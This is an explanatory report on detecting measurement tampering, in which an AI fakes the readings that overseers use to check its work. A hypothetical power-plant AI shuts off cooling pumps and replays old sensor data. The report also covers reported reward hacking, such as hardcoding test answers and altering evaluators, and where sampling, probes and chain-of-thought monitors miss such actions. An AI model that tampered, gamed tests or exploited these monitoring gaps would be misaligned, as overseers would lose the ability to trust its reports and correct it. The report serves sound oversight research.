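# Detecting measurement tampering to catch rare, high-stakes AI failures

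## What measurement tampering is and how detecting it could prevent rare failures

Measurement tampering happens when an AI system fails at a task but interferes with several of the readings that people use to check its work, so that they all show success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the problem and introduces four datasets for studying it. The paper focuses mainly on training, where an AI that is rewarded for faking results will learn to fake more of them. This report is about the paper's much briefer suggestion that a tampering detector could also stop a single disastrous action before it runs.

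Suppose an AI operates a power plant and carries out 1,000,000 actions a year. Nearly all are routine, such as opening a valve, lowering a turbine's output or ordering a spare part. But one is a script that shuts off the cooling pumps and feeds the control room a recording of the previous day's sensor readings. Temperature, flow and pressure look normal on every screen while the equipment overheats.

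The *outcome* is what people want to be true in the world after the AI acts, in this case that the plant generates electricity safely. A *measurement* is a reading that someone takes to learn whether the outcome occurred, for example with a meter, a camera, or a software test that a program has to pass. The *policy* is the AI model that chooses the actions. Measurement tampering is making several measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. Roger and colleagues reserve the term for measurements robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so a single thermometer, which can stick by accident, would not qualify. The measurements need not come from separate devices. One camera may be enough, because its video is so detailed that a forger has to get many things right at once.

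The cooling command is a *high-stakes failure*, meaning that one action, or very few, does unacceptable harm. A *low-stakes failure* does serious harm only through many actions over time. Roger and colleagues mention a power-plant AI that buys and resells electricity instead of generating any, which fits the low-stakes description well. One such trade costs little. If the AI keeps trading for months, people who thoroughly review only a sample of its actions (*sampled oversight*) have a good chance of noticing the pattern and can retrain the AI before the losses mount. The same reviewers will probably never sample the one command that shuts off the cooling, and finding it afterwards would not save the plant.

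### The diamond in a vault

The simplest of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about a theft. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run code that may add, remove or alter things. The outcome being measured is whether a diamond is still in the list at the end. The three measurements are the highest shine of any object in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A diamond scores 5 for both shine and hardness.

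If the robber takes the diamond without tampering with the measurements, all three come out negative and the theft is detected. The interesting cases are the two kinds in which all three look good.

| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector's code | Adds a piece of shiny glass at the end of the list | Puts a hard rock at the front of the list; overwrites the shine function so that it always returns 5; overwrites the printed description so that it always mentions a diamond |
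| Robber's code | Removes the last object, which is the glass | Removes the last object, which is the diamond |
| Shine | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the overwritten function |
| Hardness | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rock |
| Printed description | Mentions a diamond | Mentions a diamond |
| Diamond in the vault? | Yes | No |

An example where all measurements look good is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. Neither term describes a mistake by a detector, so the Redwood team avoided the more familiar "false positive". Someone who sees only the three readings cannot tell the two columns apart. The difference is in the code, which in this case is short enough for a person to read.

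People may not be able to tell whether a capable AI has tampered with its measurements, so the team divided its data in two. The *trusted set* holds examples that people understand well enough to know that no tampering took place. The *untrusted set* holds harder examples, where tampering is possible and the true outcome is unknown. For the vault programs, the researchers wrote 76 hard templates for actions and 29 easy ones, none of which can produce good readings once the diamond is gone. Trusted programs use only the easy templates, while untrusted programs mix easy and hard. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, half with the diamond still in place, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative readings, and 15% have readings that disagree.

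The division shows why detection is hard. On the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all three readings look good" hold for exactly the same programs. A model that learns from those programs could pick up either rule and score equally well. The two rules come apart only on the fake positives, and those sit in the untrusted set, where the learner gets no true labels. (The researchers do know whether the diamond is there, since they can inspect the list. They hold that answer back and use it to grade detectors.)

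A power company could end up with the same two sets without planning to. Suppose its AI first learns by copying human operators. People can understand what it does at this stage and rule out tampering. The company then improves the AI by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and the AI's commands gradually become harder to understand. Roger and colleagues describe this sequence as a natural source of trusted and untrusted examples.

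The vault is a toy dataset, and the team describes it as the least realistic of its four. The researchers wrote the tampering into the programs, and no AI stood to gain from it.

### How tampering differs from other reward hacking

Measurement tampering belongs to a larger family of failures called *reward hacking*. Developers usually train an AI on scores that stand in for what they want, such as the number of tests that a program passes. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes reward hacking as pursuing an unintended and unwanted strategy that scores highly. It is common. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task instead of solving the problem. Rogero found that AI agents in 2026 often write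 the expected answers to automated tests directly into their programs, or exploit the tests themselves.

Much reward hacking involves no false readings. In an early case, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race circled endlessly to collect bonus items. The score counted the items correctly but was a poor measure of winning. Rogero also cites a review by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, of 731 attempts by one Claude model at a programming benchmark. Cursor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. Copying a working answer spoils the benchmark as a test of skill, but it does not make a measurement of the code false.

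Recent work on coding agents comes closer, though its definitions of tampering vary. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) defines "evaluator tampering" as changing the evaluation procedure so that the reported score no longer reflects a model's true performance. The benchmark identifies such cases by checking whether the evaluation file has changed and by comparing the reported score with one from a clean copy of the scoring code. That comparison is impossible on the untrusted set, where no trusted measurement is available. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, an agent that edits its tests has tampered with them only if the edits weaken or bypass required checks and its final report hides or misrepresents this. The 2023 definition has no condition about a report, so the replayed sensor readings would count as tampering even if the AI wrote nothing about them.

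The 2023 definition of measurement tampering has unclear boundaries. Roger and colleagues split reward hacking into *specification gaming*, where the AI does something bad that satisfies the reward as its developers wrote it, and *reward tampering*, where the AI receives a high reward that the written rule would not have given. Measurement tampering can be either one. Faking the readings is specification gaming if the written rule is "one point when a diamond appears to be in the vault", but reward tampering if the rule is "one point when a diamond is in the vault". One reader objected that these categories blur together, and asked what distinguishes measurement tampering from ordinary specification gaming if it can be a form of it, and in what sense the measurements are robust. Later in 2023, members of the Redwood team admitted that they had found no precise definition that would settle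 whether a given dataset has the right structure.

Another of the paper's datasets, which consists of Python functions and their tests, includes an example that gives the objection some support. A function that is supposed to add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, which check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so Roger and colleagues present it as a fake positive. But nothing interfered with the tests, which were so weak that a careless programmer could have passed them by luck. This matters for predicting whether a detector that worked on one dataset should work on another, because the answer may depend on whether both contain tampering in the strict sense. It matters less for the cooling command, which falsifies several sensors at once and is hard to read as anything but tampering.

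### Where the idea comes from

The vault began as a thought experiment at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses it to search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would produce good footage by tampering with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering internally, even though it never appears on screen. They asked how to train the model to report such facts, which are in some sense available to it but not to its overseers. ARC thought the main difficulty was learning how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

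In 2022, Paul Christiano asked a narrower question in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge"): when a diamond appears on camera, does it appear there for the normal reason? Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the image stays the same because the robber built the replica to match. Christiano proposed finding the normal explanation inside the predictor, using examples free of tampering, and then testing whether that explanation still covers a new case. An overseer could do this without translating everything the predictor represents. The obstacle was that ARC had no adequate formal account of what an "explanation" is.

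Roger and colleagues studied the problem experimentally a year later, without waiting for such an account. They replaced ARC's term "sensors" with "measurements" because Christiano thought "sensors" made people picture too narrow a problem. They also considered only concrete, short-term outcomes that several measurements can check. They hoped this would make tampering easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, though they called that hope quite speculative. One reason it might is that a failed tampering attempt may leave contradictory readings, for example if the AI hacks one camera but another still works.

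### From a detector to a safeguard

Roger and colleagues proposed two uses for a working detector. The first is to make training signals more robust. A human overseer scores the AI with the help of many measurements, and the detector keeps the AI from earning a high score by faking them. This use can tolerate a little undetected tampering, as long as the detector learns from it and the share of tampering falls towards zero. The second is to catch an AI's attempt at a sudden catastrophic action. Here a single mistake may be enough to cause disaster, and measurements that arrive after the action are too late to prevent it.

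The answer to that problem is *ahead-of-time oversight*, which means judging an action before it runs. Applied to the power plant, the proposal comes down to four steps:

1. Measure. The operators choose readings that together would show whether the plant is running safely, such as coolant flow, equipment temperature and a camera on the pumps. They collect these readings after ordinary actions.
2. Predict. They train a *predictor*, a model that says what the measurements will show if a given action runs. The policy itself can serve as the basis for it.
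3. Detect. A *tampering detector*, a classifier that usually draws on the predictor's internal workings, says whether good measurements would come from a good outcome or from tampering.
4. Act before the action runs. If the predicted measurements look bad, or if the detector flags tampering, the control system holds the command back and a person examines it.

The cooling command shows why prediction alone would not be enough. An accurate predictor would forecast that the screens will show a healthy plant, because they will be replaying old readings. A more accurate predictor would give this reassuring forecast more confidently. The detector has to recognize, before the pumps stop, that the forecast is reassuring for the wrong reason. Detection that early is possible in principle because none of the techniques in the 2023 paper needs the final measurements or requires anyone to run the action.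 Roger and colleagues added that a predictor could also learn to forecast the verdict of a full ahead-of-time review, which might make it practical to check every action.

The paper discusses all of this in four paragraphs of an appendix and includes no experiments on it. According to its glossary, the paper addresses only low-stakes failures. Its experiments used fixed datasets, so no policy was choosing actions or trying to get past the detector. The appendix leaves open how reliable the predictor and the detector could become, and whether their errors would occur exactly when the policy attempts something catastrophic. If they did, the detector would add little protection.

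## What checking a sample of actions catches and what it misses

A power company would have little use for a tampering detector if its ordinary reviews could catch the cooling command, but thorough review is too slow to cover every action. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to work out what an action did and whether it helped the plant. Reviewing 10,000 of the AI's 1,000,000 yearly actions would then take about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job, and reviewing all of them would take about a hundred engineers. So the company reviews only a sample, and how well that protects it depends mostly on how many of the AI's actions are bad.

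### The chance of noticing

Let *q* be the share of actions that reviewers check, chosen at random, and *d* the probability that a reviewer who looks at a bad action recognizes it. Reviewers then notice any particular bad action with probability *qd* and miss it with probability 1 − *qd*. If the AI takes *k* bad actions, the reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − *qd*)^*k*. The chance that they notice at least one is therefore

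P = 1 − (1 − *qd*)^*k*

Suppose the plant's engineers review 1% of actions and spot 90% of the bad ones they look at, so that *qd* is 0.009.

| Bad actions in the year | Chance that reviewers notice at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 77 | 50% |
| 300 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% |

On average, the first bad action that reviewers notice is about the 111th.

The formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the problem, so it overestimates detection if reviewers' mistakes have a pattern. If reviewers always recognize nine kinds of bad action out of ten and never recognize the tenth, their average is still 90%. But if the AI takes 300 bad actions of one kind, and that kind is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance of noticing falls from 93% to about 86%, and it can never exceed 90% however many times the AI repeats the action. Measurement tampering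 could easily be the kind that reviewers miss, because an engineer who judges commands by the readings that follow them would approve the cooling command.

### Why a sample can be enough for low-stakes failures

If reviewers score a few trades badly for the AI that resells electricity, training on those scores makes its policy less likely to trade. The same policy chooses the 99% of actions that nobody reviews, so its behaviour improves there too. The company loses money only on the hundred or so trades the AI makes before reviewers discover the first bad one, and on those it makes during retraining.

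The general version of this argument comes from Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Under Christiano's definition, stakes are low when people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't need to foresee every tricky situation. If the plant gets a new turbine, for example, the policy may behave badly for a while, but continued training on recent decisions corrects it. Since no single decision matters much, the bad decisions made in the meantime do little harm overall.

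Christiano also stated the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the expected value of the future, *L* the number of decisions that pass before training catches up with a given decision, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of an AI that does what people want by no more than the order of

ρ × *L* × √*T*

This bound is attractive because the permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. If the AI makes four times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall doubles, so the loss per decision halves. The product ρ*L* is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect, and Christiano noted that the bound is meaningful only if this damage is small compared with everything at stake.

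For the plant, Christiano's bound is less useful than it seems. An AI can lose at most ρ on each decision, so the total loss can never exceed ρ*T* anyway. Ignoring the constant factor hidden by "the order of", the bound improves on that only if the lag *L* is smaller than √*T*. Over a million actions, √*T* is 1,000, so the lag would have to be under about nine hours, the time the plant takes to get through 1,000 actions. If the company retrained weekly, the lag would be about 19,000 actions, and the bound would not improve on ρ*T* for some 370 years. This is a worst case, and real training may correct a bad habit far sooner, but confidence in sampling would then rest on experience with training rather than on the formula.

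The bound also hasn't been proved for neural networks. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its error. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the error is a convex function, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, but the error of a neural network is not convex. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks anyway, partly because any difficulty gradient descent has in finding good models should hold back a misbehaving AI as much as a well-behaved one. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with that.

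A more practical worry is that the reviewers' scores may be wrong. Christiano thought the main remaining difficulty in the low-stakes case was finding a good training objective, since people cannot compute the true value of a decision whose effects may take years to appear. The plant's engineers, for instance, might score replayed readings highly. The reward hacking that METR found in frontier models in 2025 counts against the view of one reader, who returned to Christiano's post later and thought existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. Most of those exploits did little harm individually, and developers had every chance to train them away.

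Finally, the argument assumes that the AI cannot quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control. If it could do either in a few actions, the situation would be high-stakes by definition. Christiano warned that even without a sudden shock, things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. More reviews of the same quality would not help, because *d* would be close to zero for every step.

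### Why it fails for a single action

When *k* is 1, as with the cooling command, the formula reduces to *qd*, or 0.9%. With only one such action, there is no pattern to notice, and retraining comes too late to prevent the harm.

The company's review can fail to prevent harm because the command falls outside the sample or because the review comes after the harm. Reviewing more commands addresses the first problem but not necessarily the second. The table gives the chances for one bad action, assuming in every case that a reviewer recognizes it 90% of the time.

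| | Review 1% of actions | Review every action |
|---|---|---|
| After the action runs | Noticed 0.9% of the time; harm not prevented | Noticed 90% of the time; harm not prevented |
| Before the action runs | Noticed and prevented 0.9% of the time | Noticed and prevented 90% of the time |

Hiring a hundred engineers to review everything afterwards moves the company from the top left to the top right. It would probably learn why the equipment overheated and could shut the AI down before a second attempt, but it would already have lost the plant. If the company instead reviewed a sample beforehand, nearly all dangerous commands would run without anyone having looked at them.

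Whether a review comes too late depends on when the harm occurs. If the AI orders a defective valve that takes three weeks to arrive, an engineer who reviews the order two weeks later can still cancel it. If the AI shuts off the cooling, a review two weeks later would be too late to prevent the harm.

The table is also too favorable to early review. An engineer reviewing a command after it runs can inspect the pumps and ask the staff what happened, but one reviewing it beforehand has only the command and any available forecast of its effects, so *d* may well be lower. Roger and colleagues' proposal is an attempt to supply that forecast with few enough resources to use it on every action.

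### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the engineers review 10,000 actions and find nothing wrong. How reassured should the company be?

If a fraction *p* of actions is bad and the reviewers are perfect, the chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the answer is close to

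*p* = 3/*n*

After 10,000 clean reviews, the upper bound on the rate of bad actions is 0.03%, or about 300 in a million. If the reviewers recognize only 90% of bad actions, the bound rises to about 333 in a million. The reviews can't rule out rates up to these bounds, but they give no reason to think the AI has actually taken 300 bad actions. A company worried about a single bad action would need to lower the bound to one in a million, which would take 3,000,000 clean reviews, or three years of checking everything the AI does.

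OpenAI runs into the same limit with much larger samples. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from past conversations and having an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, yet OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

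The 3/*n* bound also assumes that future actions come from the same mixture as the reviewed ones. Ten thousand clean reviews from a mild winter are weak evidence about a heatwave, and the count of reviews has to start again with each new version of the policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's method, includes a forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and measured 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, so sample size was not the main problem.

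### Reviewing the riskiest-looking actions first

A company can improve its odds by choosing which actions to review. Suppose a program that uses little compute scores every action for risk, and the engineers review the 10,000 with the highest scores. If the cooling command has a 50% chance of being in that group, they notice it 45% of the time instead of 0.9%. The only extra work is building the program.

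Choosing actions to check because they look risky means the sample is no longer random. A clean record among those actions doesn't show that the others are clean too, and training on the sample gives a distorted picture of the policy's behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could partly fix this by oversampling likely misbehaviour, then weighting each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents.

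At the plant, the engineers could spend half their reviews on the 10,000 riskiest-looking actions and half on the remaining 990,000. Each reviewed action would then represent 2 actions in the risky group or 198 in the ordinary group. The engineers would have a 45% chance of catching a single bad action in the risky group, but only about a 0.45% chance in the ordinary group, half of what plain random sampling would give. If the 5,000 reviews of ordinary-looking actions found nothing bad, there could still be nearly 600 bad actions among the 990,000, by the 3/*n* rule.

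Prioritizing therefore helps only if the program gives dangerous actions high risk scores. It would probably give one to a command that openly disables a safety valve, but measurement tampering is designed, or at least selected, to look fine. If the program bases its score on the readings that an action will produce, the cooling command will get one of the lowest scores in the plant, and checking high-scoring actions first will make the tampering less likely to be discovered.

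### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Another way to learn more from a sample is to look for near misses, where an action turned out well but the policy might easily have chosen a harmful one. A count of failures leaves these out.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned the idea into a forecasting method for chatbots. They defined a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 500 will usually look safe if a tester asks it once, but it differs from one with a probability of 1 in a billion. The method has four steps:

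1. Take a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each, by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of, for example, the worst query in 100,000.

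Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, partly supports the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of them the plot is roughly straight. Jones and colleagues assumed that shape and then checked whether the forecasts were accurate.

The forecasts were often right, within wide margins. In tests with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Other tests examined whether different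 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. These worst-case forecasts missed the true probability by 0.05 on average. But the questions were multiple choice, so they may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can take real actions.

Going from 10,000 reviewed actions to 1,000,000 is a hundredfold extrapolation, well within the thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues tested. The operators would have to rerun the policy many times in a simulation of each reviewed situation and count how often it issued a dangerous command. This requires a judge who can recognize such commands, which is the original problem. The method also works only if the policy has some small probability of issuing them in ordinary situations. If the policy shuts off the cooling only when one particular engineer is on holiday, its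 probability of doing so may be practically zero everywhere else, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study adversaries who adapt.

A later method estimates tiny probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations. They collected harmful answers from it and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and, again, a reliable judge.

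Their results also show how little one test can reveal. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, it complied at least once with 74%. An innocent paraphrase of one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. If an AI plant operator is anywhere near as sensitive to small changes, a clean result in one situation is weak evidence even about situations that an engineer would call identical.

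Testers can also approach a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, although no single stage has to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. The method therefore estimates how likely a failure is, whereas deliberately hunting for failures can show only that a model is capable of something terrible. Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures are for artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs behaviour that varies in severity, as the overlong and repetitive answers they measured do. At the plant, a command that replays old sensor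 data may have no milder versions to lead a tester towards it.

Even a perfect forecast would give the company only a failure rate. That rate could be reason enough not to put the AI in charge of the plant, but the company still would not know which of next year's million commands to stop.

### Whether human review keeps pace

So far we have assumed a fixed review rate of 1%. In practice, the rate depends on how fast the AI's output grows and how many people are available to check it. Software companies offer the best evidence, because they keep records of who reviewed what.

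*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

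Both *q* and, probably, *d* fell. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people were still reviewing more code than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed had grown roughly ninefold. If the power plant had three times the actions and one and a half times the engineers, each working at the old pace, its 1% sample would shrink to about 0.5%. The chance of noticing at least one of 300 bad actions would drop from 93% to about 74%.

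He and colleagues found no rise in the share of the company's changes that developers later reversed. That is good evidence against a sudden fall in ordinary quality but, as the 3/*n* rule shows, almost no evidence about rare disasters. They also point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to a reversal, and that they studied a single firm that was unusually keen on AI.

Other studies mostly agree that AI's output strains code review, though the details differ. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined public GitHub projects and found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that did take place. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.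 At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds did not change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval.

The obvious response is to have AI do the reviewing as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 code reviewers and found that 82% had already used AI for review. Those who had were slightly more likely to report difficulty with the volume of work. Overloaded reviewers may simply be quicker to try AI, but the finding doesn't suggest that AI has eased their workload. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, well above the share that any human looked at.

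## Which cheap checks already cover every action, and what they cannot judge

When Roger and colleagues suggested using a tampering detector against rare disasters, they assumed that thorough oversight costs too much to apply to every action. That is still true of an engineer's ten-minute review, but by the end of 2026 some developers run cheaper automated checks on nearly everything their models do. If one of these checks could identify the cooling command, the power company would have little need for a tampering detector.

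### Probes on a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They did it in four steps:

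1. They had GPT-4o write example messages. Some were high-stakes, such as a complaint about negligence on a construction site, and some were low-stakes, such as an argument about where to have dinner.
2. They ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on each message and recorded the activations from layer 31 of its 80 layers.
3. They trained a set of weights to turn those activations into a score between 0 and 1. In one of the simplest designs, the score is σ(*w* · *ā*), where *ā* is the average of the activations over all tokens, *w* holds the weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
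4. They applied the same weights to new conversations.

The last step takes almost no extra compute, because the model already produces the activations while it writes its answer. A second model used as a monitor would have to process the whole conversation again, which McKenzie and colleagues estimate would take about a million times as much compute.

The researchers tested the probes on material unlike the training messages, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same job. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best model monitor caught 55%. On the plant's million actions, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a year, enough to take up all the engineers' review time. Real traffic might also be harder to classify,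 because the researchers removed ambiguous conversations from their tests.

A bigger problem for the plant is that these probes detect whether a lot is at stake, not whether something is wrong. Every command that involves the cooling system is high-stakes, and almost all of them are proper. Even a perfect probe would flag every routine pump test along with the dangerous command.

The company could train a probe on a more useful label. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will work improved it noticeably, and with more of them it overtook their best model monitor. Engineers could easily supply labels such as "disables a safety device". They could not label past commands as tampering or not tampering if they never found out which ones were. (Probes can also be trained to find tampering without such labels, and several of the Redwood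 team's techniques do this.)

Google DeepMind has adapted probes for a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were cheap to run, but probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and it cost more than ten times as much to get similar results by training directly on long inputs. Problems with multi-turn conversations and with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, also remained partly unsolved. A plant operator's AI would work from months of logs and earlier commands, so the company could expect the same trouble with long inputs.

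### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger model

A company that finds probes too inaccurate and model monitors too expensive can use a probe to select which cases the stronger model checks. Anthropic moved towards this arrangement over two generations of its defences against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier system, which ran separate classifier models alongside the chatbot. This system raised the share of refused requests by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

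*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that uses less compute. A probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 scores every exchange, and a second classifier, a separate small model, runs only on exchanges with suspicious scores. For those exchanges, the system averages the two scores to decide. The combination resisted attacks better than either part alone, and the probe alone did nearly as well as the separate classifiers.

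Anthropic's researchers tuned each system they compared to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A system with the same refusal rate at the plant would hold back about 1,000 commands a year, or three a day. An engineer could examine all 1,000 in about 170 hours.

McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model improved their probe even when the model alone performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. They sent the model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores for those conversations. That made sense in their tests, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. At the plant, the median action is a routine valve adjustment, so the company would do better to send the actions with the highest probe scores. If it sent the top 5%, the language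 model would review 50,000 actions a year instead of a million.

The drawback of this saving is that the stronger model never checks an action that the probe confidently passes. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, because a request for help with a weapon, or an answer that provides it, usually contains some sign of the danger in its text, and developers can write as many examples as they need. But a plant command can be dangerous because of what it does to pumps and sensors, even if its text doesn't resemble any example of harm.

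### Models that read an agent's actions and reasoning

An AI agent leaves a longer record than a chatbot. Its transcript contains the instructions it received, the commands it issued, the results that came back and often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before acting. A second model can read the transcript and raise an alarm. Such monitoring is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

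Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. For example, a command that switches the control room to recorded data may be part of a training exercise or an attempt to hide a fault. The command could be identical in both cases, but the reasoning that led to it would differ.

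OpenAI uses this method on the coding agents that work inside the company. Its monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, receives everything the agent saw, wrote and did, and passes the more serious cases to people. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reported that the monitor read tens of millions of agent runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests, and no real conversation set off an alert of the highest severity.

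These figures are better evidence about the workload than about accuracy. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and some they had missed. But successful tampering is hard for employees to notice and therefore to report. By the 3/*n* rule, ten million runs without a top-severity alert would put the rate of such behaviour below about one in three million, if the monitor recognizes it.

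The monitor also reads transcripts only after the agent has acted. IT Brief Australia's report mentions checking actions beforehand as a future possibility if the system becomes faster. At the plant, a monitor like this would detect the cooling command only after the pumps had stopped.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Frontier models can solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what that reasoning shows when told to. Taylor and colleagues say some of these changes came faster than AISI had anticipated.

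OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the same two abilities to ordinary steps in building a model. Better initial training on text and some architecture changes help a model reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give it more control over what it writes. The study calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. An earlier OpenAI study had more encouraging results. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that later training made them worse at it. The two studies disagree about the effect of later training, so the trend may depend on how each developer trains its models.

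*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 77% of the time. When the reasoning is uninformative, a monitor can still judge the actions, but it has to work out their effects from the actions alone.

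### How much the laboratories monitor

A check may not cover every action even if it is cheap enough to do so. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. This is the clearest case in the large laboratories' statements of automated oversight covering almost every action, though it concerns one kind of agent inside one company.

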